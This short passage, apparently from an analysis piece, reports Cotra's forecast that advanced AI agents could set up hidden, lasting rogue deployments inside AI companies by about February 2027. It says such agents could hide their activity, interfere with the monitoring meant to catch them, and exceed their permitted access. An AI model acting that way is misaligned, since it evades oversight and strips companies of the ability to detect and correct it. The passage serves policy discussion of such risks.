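Cotra doubts that people can count on another warning as clear as the Hugging Face break-in. Later groups of agents could hide their activity better, and AI companies could play down what they find. Cotra expects the most advanced agents to be able to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company by about February 2027. Such a deployment could interfere with the monitoring needed to detect it, so a rule that relies on the company's logs would have to be in force before then.
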